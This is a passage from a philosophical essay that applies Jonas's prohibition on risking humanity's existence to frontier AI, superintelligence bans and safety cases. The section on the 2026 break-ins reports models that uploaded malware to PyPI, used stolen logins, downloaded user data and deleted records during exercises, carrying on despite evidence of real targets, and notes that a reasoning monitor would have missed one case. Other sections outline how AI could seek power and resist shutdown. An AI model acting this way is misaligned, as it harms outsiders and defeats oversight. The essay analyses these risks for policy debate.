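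Coronel Tarancón would rule out any fear that the international scientific community doesn't support. This test works quite well for climate change, which thousands of scientists in rival countries study, but less well for a new technology that only its builders understand. In that case, a government could pay outside experts to look for dangers, give them access to the evidence, and publish their findings along with the builders' reply. The public would still have to trust somebody, but it wouldn't have to rely on a single source.

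It is also unclear whether fear moves people to act. Many campaigners prefer hopeful messages because they think apocalyptic ones paralyse people. Coronel Tarancón, however, cites a 2016 study by Hornsey and Fielding, who found no evidence that messages about progress in cutting emissions are effective. The Spanish anthropologist Yayo Herrero suggests that fear paralyses people only when they don't know which way to run. People warned about a planned experiment can demand that nobody carry it out, but a warning about the whole of industrial civilisation leaves them with much less idea of what to do.

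### People nobody asked

Even honest warnings reach only some of the people who would bear the risk. When physicists tested the first atomic bomb, hardly anyone outside the project knew about the possible danger to the atmosphere. People not yet born could not have been consulted.

Consent can make it permissible to endanger someone, but usually only the person who consents. A surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who agrees to it, but may not operate on a whole ward because most of the patients voted in favour. Democracies do let majorities bind minorities on matters such as taxes. This is tolerable partly because the losers can try to reverse the decision at the next election, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. In *The Limits of Tolerance and Responsibility*, Kolednjak argues that the liberal case for tolerance assumes that harms are reversible and that people have responsibilities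 only to those who already exist. He concludes from Jonas's ethics that tolerance isn't justified where it endangers the long-term conditions of human life.

Requiring everyone's consent would give each of eight billion people a veto. That would protect humanity from new gambles, but it would be disastrous if humanity were already in danger. In an epidemic that threatened to kill everyone, one person could veto a risky treatment, and another could object just as reasonably to going without it.

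Discourse ethics avoids this problem by asking what all possible participants in an argument would accept under ideal conditions. Böhler words the resulting duty in the plural, as an imperative of global co-responsibility. On this view, people may not hand the decision to a guardian. They must argue about it in public, and some must speak for those who can't take part. An official who hid evidence of a danger would do wrong even if the final decision was right.

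Böhler also explains that Apel thought people may act strategically, without trying to reach an agreement, when argument is impossible, provided the ideal community would approve of this in that situation. For example, the police don't have to debate with someone who is about to release a deadly virus. This permits much less than the noble lie does. It could justify tricking the person with the virus, but hardly a policy of deceiving a public that is willing to listen.

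In the 1987 address, Spaemann objected to discourse ethics on the grounds that agreement doesn't prove a claim true. If the living carelessly agree on something false, people who had no part in the discussion will suffer the consequences. This is a serious warning to parliaments, but Apel could accept it, because he measured real agreements against the one an ideal community would reach, which they may fail to match. However, nobody can convene that community, so somebody has to judge what it would say, and that person may be mistaken or biased. Spaemann admitted that nobody has privileged access to the conditions of survival and that people must therefore discuss them, so his position doesn't support a guardian either.

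### If everyone alive agreed

Suppose a gamble has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity suddenly and painlessly, and will otherwise cure every disease. If every adult in the world understood it and freely agreed to it, would their agreement make it permissible?

About a quarter of the people alive are under fifteen, and more than 350,000 babies are born every day, so the agreement would leave out many people too young to consent, including everyone born after it was made. This objection isn't decisive, because parents already accept some risks on their children's behalf. They agree to vaccinations that very occasionally cause serious harm because the children stand to benefit. They could accept a gamble on curing every disease for the same reason.

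Jonas would still reject the wager even if everyone alive agreed to it. Sudden extinction would leave no later people to complain, so his refusal has to rest on humanity's duty to exist, which the living can't waive. They are more like trustees, who can't give away an estate merely because they all want to.

Consent isn't enough in some other cases either. John Stuart Mill argued that people can't sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good, and courts today won't enforce such a contract. This example supports Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity's essence, because people would survive and might regret the bargain. It gives less support to his ban on risking extinction, because nobody would be left to regret anything. Someone who rejects the duty to exist can consistently say that the adults' agreement answers every complaint except the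 children's, but anyone who thinks it is bad if future people never live will still have an objection.

The disagreement matters less in practice than in theory, since eight billion people will never all agree to such a gamble. Anyone who wants to take one will have to rely on the approval of a company board, a government or at best a majority of voters. Jonas and a strict defender of consent would both say such approval isn't enough.

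### A constitutional limit or a guardian

Democracies already prevent majorities from making some decisions. Under the German constitution, parliament can't abolish the principle of human dignity or democracy, even by a unanimous vote. In the 1987 speech, Jonas proposed that constitutions protect society's basic duties towards the future as they protect individual rights. He admitted that he knew little about constitutional law and was relying on an expert's advice.

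Under his proposal, companies could no longer introduce new technologies that might have irreversible effects on later generations simply because there was a market for them. These technologies would be forbidden unless the legislature expressly approved them, perhaps after a long moratorium and by more than a simple majority.

Requiring two thirds of the legislature to approve a project is weaker than Jonas's prohibition, because that majority could still wager humanity's existence. An absolute rule would have to be one that no majority could set aside, like the German constitution's protection of human dignity. Moratoria and large majorities would still help decide whether a particular project falls under the rule.

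Germany has tried something similar. Chacón Aguirre notes that it added responsibility for future generations to its constitution in 1994, a year after Jonas died. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court found part of its climate law unconstitutional. Hoppe quotes the court's reasoning that, under certain conditions, the constitution requires the state to protect freedom over time and to spread opportunities for freedom proportionately across generations. The law had set targets only up to 2030 and left most of the effort until later, when drastic emissions cuts would have severely restricted people's lives. Parliament adopted stricter targets within months. The ruling thus led an elected government to ask more of its voters, something Jonas had feared might require a tyrant.

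The precedent has limits. The court upheld the claims of young people who were already alive and worried about their own future freedom, and it didn't recognise rights of the unborn. This would matter less in a case about extinction, since living people would have their own lives to defend. A two-thirds majority in both chambers could also remove the duty to future generations, which makes it less secure than the protection of dignity.

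Constitutional judges are guardians too, but they can't act until somebody brings a case, they have to publish their reasons, and later judges can overrule them. They would be most dangerous when interpreting the half of the prohibition that protects humanity's essence. One judge might find that genetic treatment for blindness threatens that essence, and another that life in a crowded city does. It would be safer for a constitution to forbid gambles with survival and to protect humanity's essence through specific rights, such as those against slavery and forced medical treatment.

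A constitution also binds only one country, but a laboratory in another country could endanger all of humanity. The strongest argument for a guardian is that somebody may need to stop such a laboratory. Treaties alone can fail to do so. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons before the accident at Sverdlovsk, but that treaty provided for no regular inspections. The later convention on chemical weapons does, and its inspectors can enter factories without governing the countries they visit. But they depend on governments to let them in, and a determined government can refuse.

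Jonas doubted democracy mostly because he wasn't sure it could get people to consume less for generations. He said in 1987 that his constitutional proposal wouldn't solve this, because it covered only new developments, not harm already under way. He didn't know how a country could change its whole way of life without mass unemployment, and he left the problem to economists. Democracies can sometimes impose long sacrifices. Britain rationed food from 1940 to 1954, and people largely put up with it, partly because everyone had a ration book. But the country was at war when rationing began, and parliament postponed the general election until 1945.

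Refusing a new gamble is easier in that people only have to do without something they have never had, but harder in that nothing has gone wrong yet and the promised benefits may be large. A democracy would have to recognise the danger in time. If it expected to have only days to act, it could give an agency the power to halt a project for a few weeks while a court examined the evidence. The agency could still make mistakes, but it would have no power to decide how people live.

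## Is frontier AI a forbidden wager?

Physicists could answer fears about the first atomic bomb with a calculation, and fears about the Brookhaven collider by pointing out that the Moon had survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. Nobody has either kind of answer for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Many people who do this work expect it to lead to *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms people at practically everything. No established theory predicts how such a system would behave, and there is no example of one in nature.

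Jonas's prohibition applies only to well-grounded dangers, so a lack of reassurance about AI isn't enough to bring it under the prohibition. Even if the danger is well grounded, building AI might be exempt as a rescue from something worse. The prohibition might also cover AI that kills nobody, if people lost the capacity for freedom and responsibility that Jonas regarded as humanity's essence.

### How AI could end humanity

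Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made the best-known case for the danger in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. They adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can read its aims from those numbers.
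2. Training rewards behaviour, so a system can perform well and still end up with aims that nobody chose. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them.
3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. A capable enough system would therefore have a reason to gain power and to stop people from switching it off.
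4. A system far more capable than people would win a conflict with them, though nobody can say in advance how.
5. People would have to get this right the first time, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that the two regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. A follower of Jonas doesn't have to agree with them on this, because the prohibition also applies to a small danger if there are good grounds for thinking it exists.

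Critics dispute several of the steps. Natural selection may be a poor model for training, because developers choose what a system learns from, test it, and retrain it if they dislike the result. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that people can keep control of AI systems by restricting what the systems have access to. Bostrom adds that some or all people might survive even a superintelligence with the wrong aims.

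Other critics distrust the people giving the warnings. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology leaders who say that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can make it safe. These objections are a good reason to check what companies say about their own products. But a warning can be true even if somebody profits from it, and Yudkowsky wants the whole industry to stop.

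The sceptics' old argument that machines would stay far below human ability is now much harder to maintain. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026 and was speeding up work on the next model. If AI systems eventually build their own successors with little human help (*recursive self-improvement*), people will have less time to find mistakes before the systems become too powerful to correct.

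### The break-ins of 2026

Nobody can test the whole argument without building a superintelligence, but weaker systems have already done damage. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which versions of Claude broke into other organisations' computers. The models were doing security exercises that required finding a piece of data hidden on a target machine. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

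Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed a phone number to sign up for email, so it tried to find cryptocurrency to buy one with. When this failed, it found a free disposable email address. It then uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

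The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation in July but no longer did by September. Investigators had by then rerun the episode from various points, making it clearer that the targets were real. In these reruns the model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies given the same evidence without the history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

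The other cases were only slightly less alarming. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A research model stopped its attack once it detected that the internet was real, but it continued in most reruns.

These incidents support parts of the causal argument. The models harmed outsiders because this helped them with a task, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. One of the company's new monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that nothing was real. Restricting access, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, also looks less dependable when one configuration mistake can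 remove the restriction.

The incidents don't show that AI systems seek power for themselves. Each model was working alone on an exercise that called for an attack, without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other models, evade oversight or pursue some further goal. Instead, the models ignored signs that they could do real harm because they were trying to finish the task. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5, so better training may reduce the problem. Anthropic was investigating itself, although it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to the records.

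Rendall's test for a well-grounded danger requires a developed causal account with evidence behind it. The danger from superintelligence meets this test, though the danger from a program that books flights hardly does. The causal account exists, and there is now some evidence that AI systems acquire tendencies their developers didn't want and can't reliably detect. There is no direct evidence for the step from a reckless model to one that could defeat humanity, and people can't safely wait for any. The physicists of 1942 were in a similar position, because they knew of a plausible way the atmosphere could ignite and had no proof that it wouldn't.

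The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues against demanding much more evidence before taking such warnings seriously. His example is cold fusion, or nuclear fusion at room temperature, which two chemists claimed to have achieved in 1989. Other laboratories failed to repeat the result, and the subject became so disreputable that scientists could damage their careers by studying it. Price thinks this was a mistake even if cold fusion is unlikely, because missing a real source of cheap energy would be far worse than running some fruitless experiments. Warnings about catastrophic technologies face the same problem. The dangers are new, data are scarce, and the people who raise the alarm look like cranks, but dismissing a true warning could mean losing everything.

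Price's argument supports a low standard for concern and investigation, where false alarms do little harm. Someone who smells gas calls an engineer without first deciding that a leak is more likely than not, but a smell in one kitchen doesn't justify evacuating a city. Under Jonas's rule, the same judgement of risk leads to a ban, and a false alarm could deprive people of a great deal. Superintelligence easily meets Price's standard, but it meets Jonas's by a narrower margin because nobody can test the last steps of the argument that it threatens humanity's existence.

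### Jonas in defence of Yudkowsky

The Brazilian philosopher Fernando Henriques uses Jonas to defend Yudkowsky in *Entre a destruição e a redenção* (2025). The article discusses a piece Yudkowsky wrote for *Time* in March 2023, when thousands of people were signing an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. He expected that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, and he wanted an indefinite worldwide halt.

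Henriques says he isn't competent to defend Yudkowsky on technical grounds, so he relies on Jonas's method. Under this method, people should picture the long-term effects of AI and let themselves feel *temor*, a fear that prompts them to take responsibility, which he distinguishes from *medo*, a fear that paralyses. They should then give the bad prognosis priority over the good one. Yudkowsky had written about the danger AI posed to his daughter, and Henriques sees in this the concern for future generations that Jonas started from.

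His main argument compares two mistakes. If the critics of AI are right and development continues, everyone dies and no later generation is born. If the enthusiasts are right and development stops, the world loses only some technological progress and some competition between companies.

This is a faithful application of Jonas, and it shares some of his weaknesses. Henriques writes that a merely possible danger is enough reason to pause AI, which invites the objection that almost any action could end in disaster. He would do better to rely on evidence, and he does cite some. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that human failure to control advanced AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. But the median was 5 percent among others in the same survey who were asked about AI causing such an outcome in any way.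 A broader danger can't be less likely than a narrower one, so the figures are better evidence of researchers' worry than of the actual odds.

The comparison also leaves out most of the harm a halt could do. If AI could cure fatal diseases, people would die waiting for the cures, and Bostrom's paper is about how much those deaths should count.

### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. He therefore rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and Russian roulette. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who could die in surgery but will certainly die soon without it.

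His simplest model asks which choice gives people now alive more years. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. If it goes well, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At that death rate, people would live about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if:

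(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. That threshold depends heavily on the assumption that success would bring very long lives. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

Waiting could make the operation safer, so Bostrom also considers when to launch. In his basic timing model, safety research shrinks the danger by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. It follows from his equations that if the danger starts high, people should launch once it has fallen to:

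(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate of 1 in 40, *m*₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the danger. If research removes a tenth of the danger each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch point is about 19 percent. At that level, another year of research would reduce the chance of extinction by about two percentage points, but ordinary deaths during that year would be about as great a loss. If research halves the danger each year, the launch point is about 3 percent.

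Bostrom adds many refinements, such as giving less weight to distant years, and usually finds the best delay is between a few months and a few years. He suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly, because researchers will learn most about safety once they can study the finished system. He warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

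The models give no weight to anyone who doesn't yet exist. Bostrom chose this *person-affecting* view deliberately. In a note to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising the risk of extinction, but set it aside for later work that might never get done. In 2003 he had argued that if possible future people count, even very long delays could be worthwhile to make extinction less likely. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes the new paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

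Jonas had drawn the opposite conclusion from nearly the same comparison. He held that a patient may choose a cure that could be fatal, but humanity may not. When a patient dies in surgery, there are still other patients, and the surgeon may do better next time. Humanity is also not terminally ill. "If nobody builds it, everyone dies" is true of every person now alive, but humanity, which the prohibition protects, can continue through later generations.

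The analogy also has a problem with consent. A heart patient signs a consent form, whereas Torres (2026) complains in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people. If the companies did ask, no single launch date would suit everyone. Under Bostrom's formula, if we again assume that research removes a tenth of the danger each year, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch once the danger has fallen to about 48 percent, while someone with seventy years left should wait until it is about 11 percent.

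Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and points out that old, sick and poor people generally have the most to gain from haste. He argues that if society should give priority to the worst off, it should launch sooner. This is a serious challenge to anyone who lives comfortably and calls the present human condition bearable. But a doctor may not give a dangerous drug to both a dying patient and a healthy one just because the dying one needs it. The dying patient might not want that either. A grandmother might accept a 48 percent chance of death for herself and refuse to impose it on her grandchildren. Bostrom thinks that such concerns roughly cancel out, since grandchildren also want their grandparents to live, but they can want that without being willing to risk everybody's life for it.

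The emergency exception lets people stake a great deal to avert a supreme evil, but never humanity's existence, however great the evil. An early death from cancer may seem to be such an evil, and Jonas would probably have supported almost any ordinary medical research to prevent it. But he didn't think mortality as such was a supreme evil, because people have always lived with it and it makes room for newcomers who see the world afresh. Late in life he wrote an essay on mortality as both a burden and a blessing.

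Bostrom also argues that superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, such as war and engineered diseases. Jonas would need to take this argument more seriously. If humanity's existence is already at stake, the most sensible reading of the prohibition allows people to take a risk to save it. Suppose other dangers carry a 10 percent chance of extinction per century, as the Stern Review assumed, and superintelligence would end them. Suppose also that launching it today carries a 10 percent risk, and that fifty years of research would reduce this to 1 percent.

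- Launch today: 90 percent chance of survival
- Launch in fifty years: 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 percent

Waiting is safer on these figures, and would be unless the other dangers were nearly twice as great. That could change if research were slower. Anyone who defends the wager as a rescue would also have to show that nothing safer would work. Bostrom himself notes that effective treatments for ageing might come from weaker AI or ordinary medicine, and that much longer delays could then be worthwhile.

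### If a rival would build it anyway

Developers can also present themselves as rescuers by saying that if they don't build superintelligence, somebody worse will. Henriques quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who observed that fatalism makes the race seem inevitable and that people then use its inevitability to justify going faster.

Jonas's answer would depend on what the rival might do. A government may fear that a hostile country would use superintelligence to conquer it. Conquest can be a supreme evil, so Jonas's emergency exception would let the government risk a great deal, perhaps even the nation, but it wouldn't cover a superintelligence that might kill everyone. The exception might cover fully autonomous weapons, which could kill many people but wouldn't obviously endanger the species. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies may eventually need such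 weapons if their adversaries deploy them first, according to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026).

A company may instead fear that a careless rival's superintelligence would kill everyone. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent from the rival's system and 10 percent from the careful company's. Going ahead halves the danger if the rival is certain to succeed unless the careful company finishes first, but increases it if the rival's chance of success is below 50 percent. If the rival launches its own system anyway, humanity faces both risks, and the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent.

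The rival can use the same argument. Each company points to the other's work as the emergency that justifies its own, although there would be no emergency if both stopped. A company can truthfully say it can't end the race alone, and Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. But a company that wants to rescue humanity, and not merely to win, should also try hard to get an agreement that would make the rescue unnecessary.

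The claim that a rival will succeed needs evidence as well. In late 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German atomic bomb project, which the Americans had feared, was far behind the American one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project around that time because he thought it had lost its original purpose, but hardly anyone followed him.

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI experts on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) also said that AI's future depends on human choices. He added that people who see its development merely as a race may look only at the finish line and forget those left behind. This puts the burden of proof on those who say that governments can't stop the race, though it doesn't prove that governments can.

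### People alive but not in charge

Superintelligence might also cure diseases, prevent wars and kill nobody, but make every important decision itself. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone at a large AI lab who expected roughly this. He didn't prefer it, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience that this expectation is a "silent consensus" in the industry. He said people share it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

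In November 2026 a public quarrel broke out over whether to hand authority to AI. Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view often begin with self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are safer than human drivers, people who insist on driving put lives at risk. If AI can also prevent disasters better than any official, they say, refusing to give it control may be irrational or even unethical. Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both spoke in favor of human control.

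Amodei answered that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

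Whatever Amodei meant earlier, his distinction helps apply Jonas's rule. A passenger in a self-driving car is as capable of responsibility as a passenger on a train. People can delegate many tasks this way without losing anything Jonas wanted to protect.

Government by a superintelligence would be different if people could never end it. Responsibility, as Jonas understood it, requires power over something vulnerable. A mother under a perfect machine guardian could still feed her baby, but if the guardian would step in whenever she failed, the baby's life would no longer depend on her. Nothing important would depend on voters or scientists either. People might still feel responsible, but they would be responsible for very little. On this reading, a permanent handover falls under the part of the prohibition that protects humanity's essence, even if everyone agrees to it and is happy afterwards.

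One objection is that most people in history have lived under rulers they didn't choose, and they were no less human for it. Jonas himself distinguished political freedom from the freedom of the species. But human rulers grow old, quarrel with one another and depend on subjects who can refuse to obey. A superintelligence might have none of these weaknesses. A dictatorship that could never end would threaten the freedom of the species, which ordinary dictatorships leave intact.

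The main question is whether people could take back control. A parliament could let an AI system set interest rates for a year and then vote on whether to continue. But that vote would be of little use if nobody could judge the system's decisions or still knew how to set rates, because parliament would have the legal right to take over without the knowledge to do it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose greatest fear is that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

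Humanity could lose control in this way without a hostile machine or a single decision to hand over power. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, thinks the world is approaching a point where key decisions could pass from people to machines. Each step towards that point could be sensible. A hospital might let AI diagnose patients because it makes fewer mistakes than doctors, who might then get too little practice to notice when it is wrong. Jonas worried most about this kind of gradual catastrophe. Fear of it is better grounded than fear of extinction in one respect, because it relies mostly on familiar human behaviour. But the gradual catastrophe is less dangerous in another, because people have time to notice and object, as many were doing in November 2026. The prohibition would forbid the step after which nobody could turn back, but nobody knows in advance which step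 that is.

In his October address, Leo XIV proposed a limit that doesn't depend on finding that step. Under it, decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain subject to human control that is effective, informed and responsible. The requirement that control be informed addresses Harari's worry, because people can't have informed control over a decision they don't understand. The limit need not rule out self-driving cars. People can't approve each turn of the wheel, but they can set the rules, examine the records after a crash and take the cars off the road. They couldn't do the same with a superintelligence that they couldn't understand and that was able to resist them.

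Like Jonas, the Pope makes some limits absolute and gives human responsibility as a reason, warning that legal personhood for machines could obscure it. He also said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. But his limit applies to what people let AI decide, and he didn't call for a ban on building more capable systems.

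This half of the prohibition may also apply to people who want to stop superintelligence. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest genetically engineered geniuses could help the world build it safely. Jonas would have asked who was choosing the design, as he did about genetic control in general.

### Which answers bring AI under the prohibition

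The verdict on an AI project depends on the answers to three questions:

| Is there a well-grounded danger of extinction? | Would the project rescue humanity from a greater danger? | Could people take control back? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Allowed |
| No | No | No | Forbidden, to protect humanity's essence |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Forbidden |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed, if nothing safer would work |
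| Yes or no | Yes | No | Unclear |

Most AI in use today belongs in the first row. On the evidence available in late 2026, an attempt to build superintelligence belongs in the third, because the danger has a plausible cause that nobody knows how to rule out, and longer lives and greater wealth would improve human life rather than rescue humanity. A sceptic who accepts Jonas's rule could still move the project to the first row by giving good reasons to think that a system with the wrong aims would fail to defeat humanity and that people could keep control of it. A developer who claimed to be rescuing humanity would need evidence that there was a greater danger to avert and that people could switch the system off afterwards.

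In the last row, people survive under a machine they can never remove, which is the future that the person Teslo met was resigned to. Jonas didn't say whether this would be better than extinction. He wanted humanity to continue so that responsibility wouldn't disappear from the world. If the machine might one day fail or give up power, survival would keep responsibility possible. If the machine were certain to keep power forever, almost everyone would still prefer survival, but Jonas's argument gives little reason for that preference.

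## What the rule would require of AI companies and governments

If Jonas's prohibition covers the attempt to build superintelligence, someone has to prevent it. People who agree on that might ask governments to ban superintelligence, to let developers continue only once they have shown that it is safe, or to set an acceptable chance of catastrophe and stop only the developers who exceed it.

### Banning superintelligence

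In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and the public strongly supported building it. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The signatories were a very mixed group, and Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist.

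Jonas could accept the first condition more easily than the second. If scientists came to agree that people could build superintelligence safely, the danger would no longer be well grounded and his rule would no longer forbid the attempt. But he didn't think the living could authorise a wager with humanity, however many of them agreed. For him, public support could be required in addition to safety but couldn't replace it.

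In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that goes further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as either a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying either.

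In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan (2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department, and violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

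Some people who work at AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Jonas made much the same objection to gambling for improvement. The bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress, but *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo 2026) reports that lawmakers in Britain are also seeking a ban.

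The bill also forbids "precursor" traits, which it defines as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the first trait on the list is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors say that today's models can automate such research. The magazine concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that companies already have, and it objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, a term that the original bill uses once and never defines.

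Jonas had the same difficulty. He wanted people to watch over the beginnings of a technology because they have less freedom at each later step, which is a good reason to ban precursors. But "could lead to" sets no standard of evidence. Much ordinary computer science could lead to superintelligence, just as, in Godard's objection, almost any action could lead to disaster. A law closer to Jonas's rule would name only traits for which someone can explain the path to catastrophe. Automated AI research is a good candidate, because it leaves people less time to find mistakes. Such a law could forbid companies from using a model to build stronger successors but let them use it for other work.

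Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary and wants a federal AI agency. But he thinks a permanent ban by one country is too broad and would leave the United States behind.

Marcus is closer to Jonas than the sponsors are on whether a ban should be permanent, because new knowledge could end Jonas's prohibition. Only the half of the rule that protects humanity's essence could support a permanent ban, and only if superintelligence would inevitably take control away from people.

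### Making developers show that it is safe

Marcus prefers a proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Under it, developers could keep making specialised tools and general systems well below the current frontier. They could build stronger systems only if they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient alignment (systems with the aims people intend), control and oversight.

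This shifts the burden of proof. A company can normally make a new product unless somebody shows it is dangerous, but since 1938 American companies have had to provide evidence that a new drug is safe. The burden matters most when there is little evidence, because whoever carries it loses. If nobody can tell whether a new AI system would escape human control, its developer may go ahead under the usual arrangement but must stop under Aguirre's.

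Godard warned that a general demand for proof of harmlessness would stop almost everything. Jonas's requirement of good grounds suggests avoiding this by dividing the burden of proof. Critics would first have to explain how a project could destroy humanity and give some evidence for their account. The developer would have to answer only after they had done so. Most developers would never have to answer such a case, but a company trying to build superintelligence would have to.

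To satisfy Jonas's rule, a company would also have to show that the critics' account of the disaster doesn't apply to its system, as the physicists of 1942 tried to show that a fire in the atmosphere would go out. Suppose it showed instead that its new system has only one chance in 10,000 of killing everyone and will probably cure cancer. An official who weighs risks against benefits might approve the system, but a follower of Jonas would refuse, because the company has confirmed that the danger is real.

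In engineering, a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a weak AI system, the argument can simply be that the system couldn't defeat humanity even if it tried. The developers of a superintelligence couldn't say this, so they would have to argue that its aims are good or that their safeguards would hold even if its aims were bad.

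They can't yet make either argument convincingly. Nobody can read a system's aims from the numbers inside it. Researchers have described what a safety case based on safeguards might look like, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that nobody has demonstrated one. It also finds no documented case of a leading lab putting into production the methods proposed for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors.

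More testing wouldn't be enough. After *n* independent trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that a system's failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million such trials. To test a superintelligence realistically, developers would have to give it millions of real opportunities to take over, and they might not survive the first failure. Trials in a sealed laboratory are safer but provide weaker evidence, because the system may behave differently once it can do real harm.

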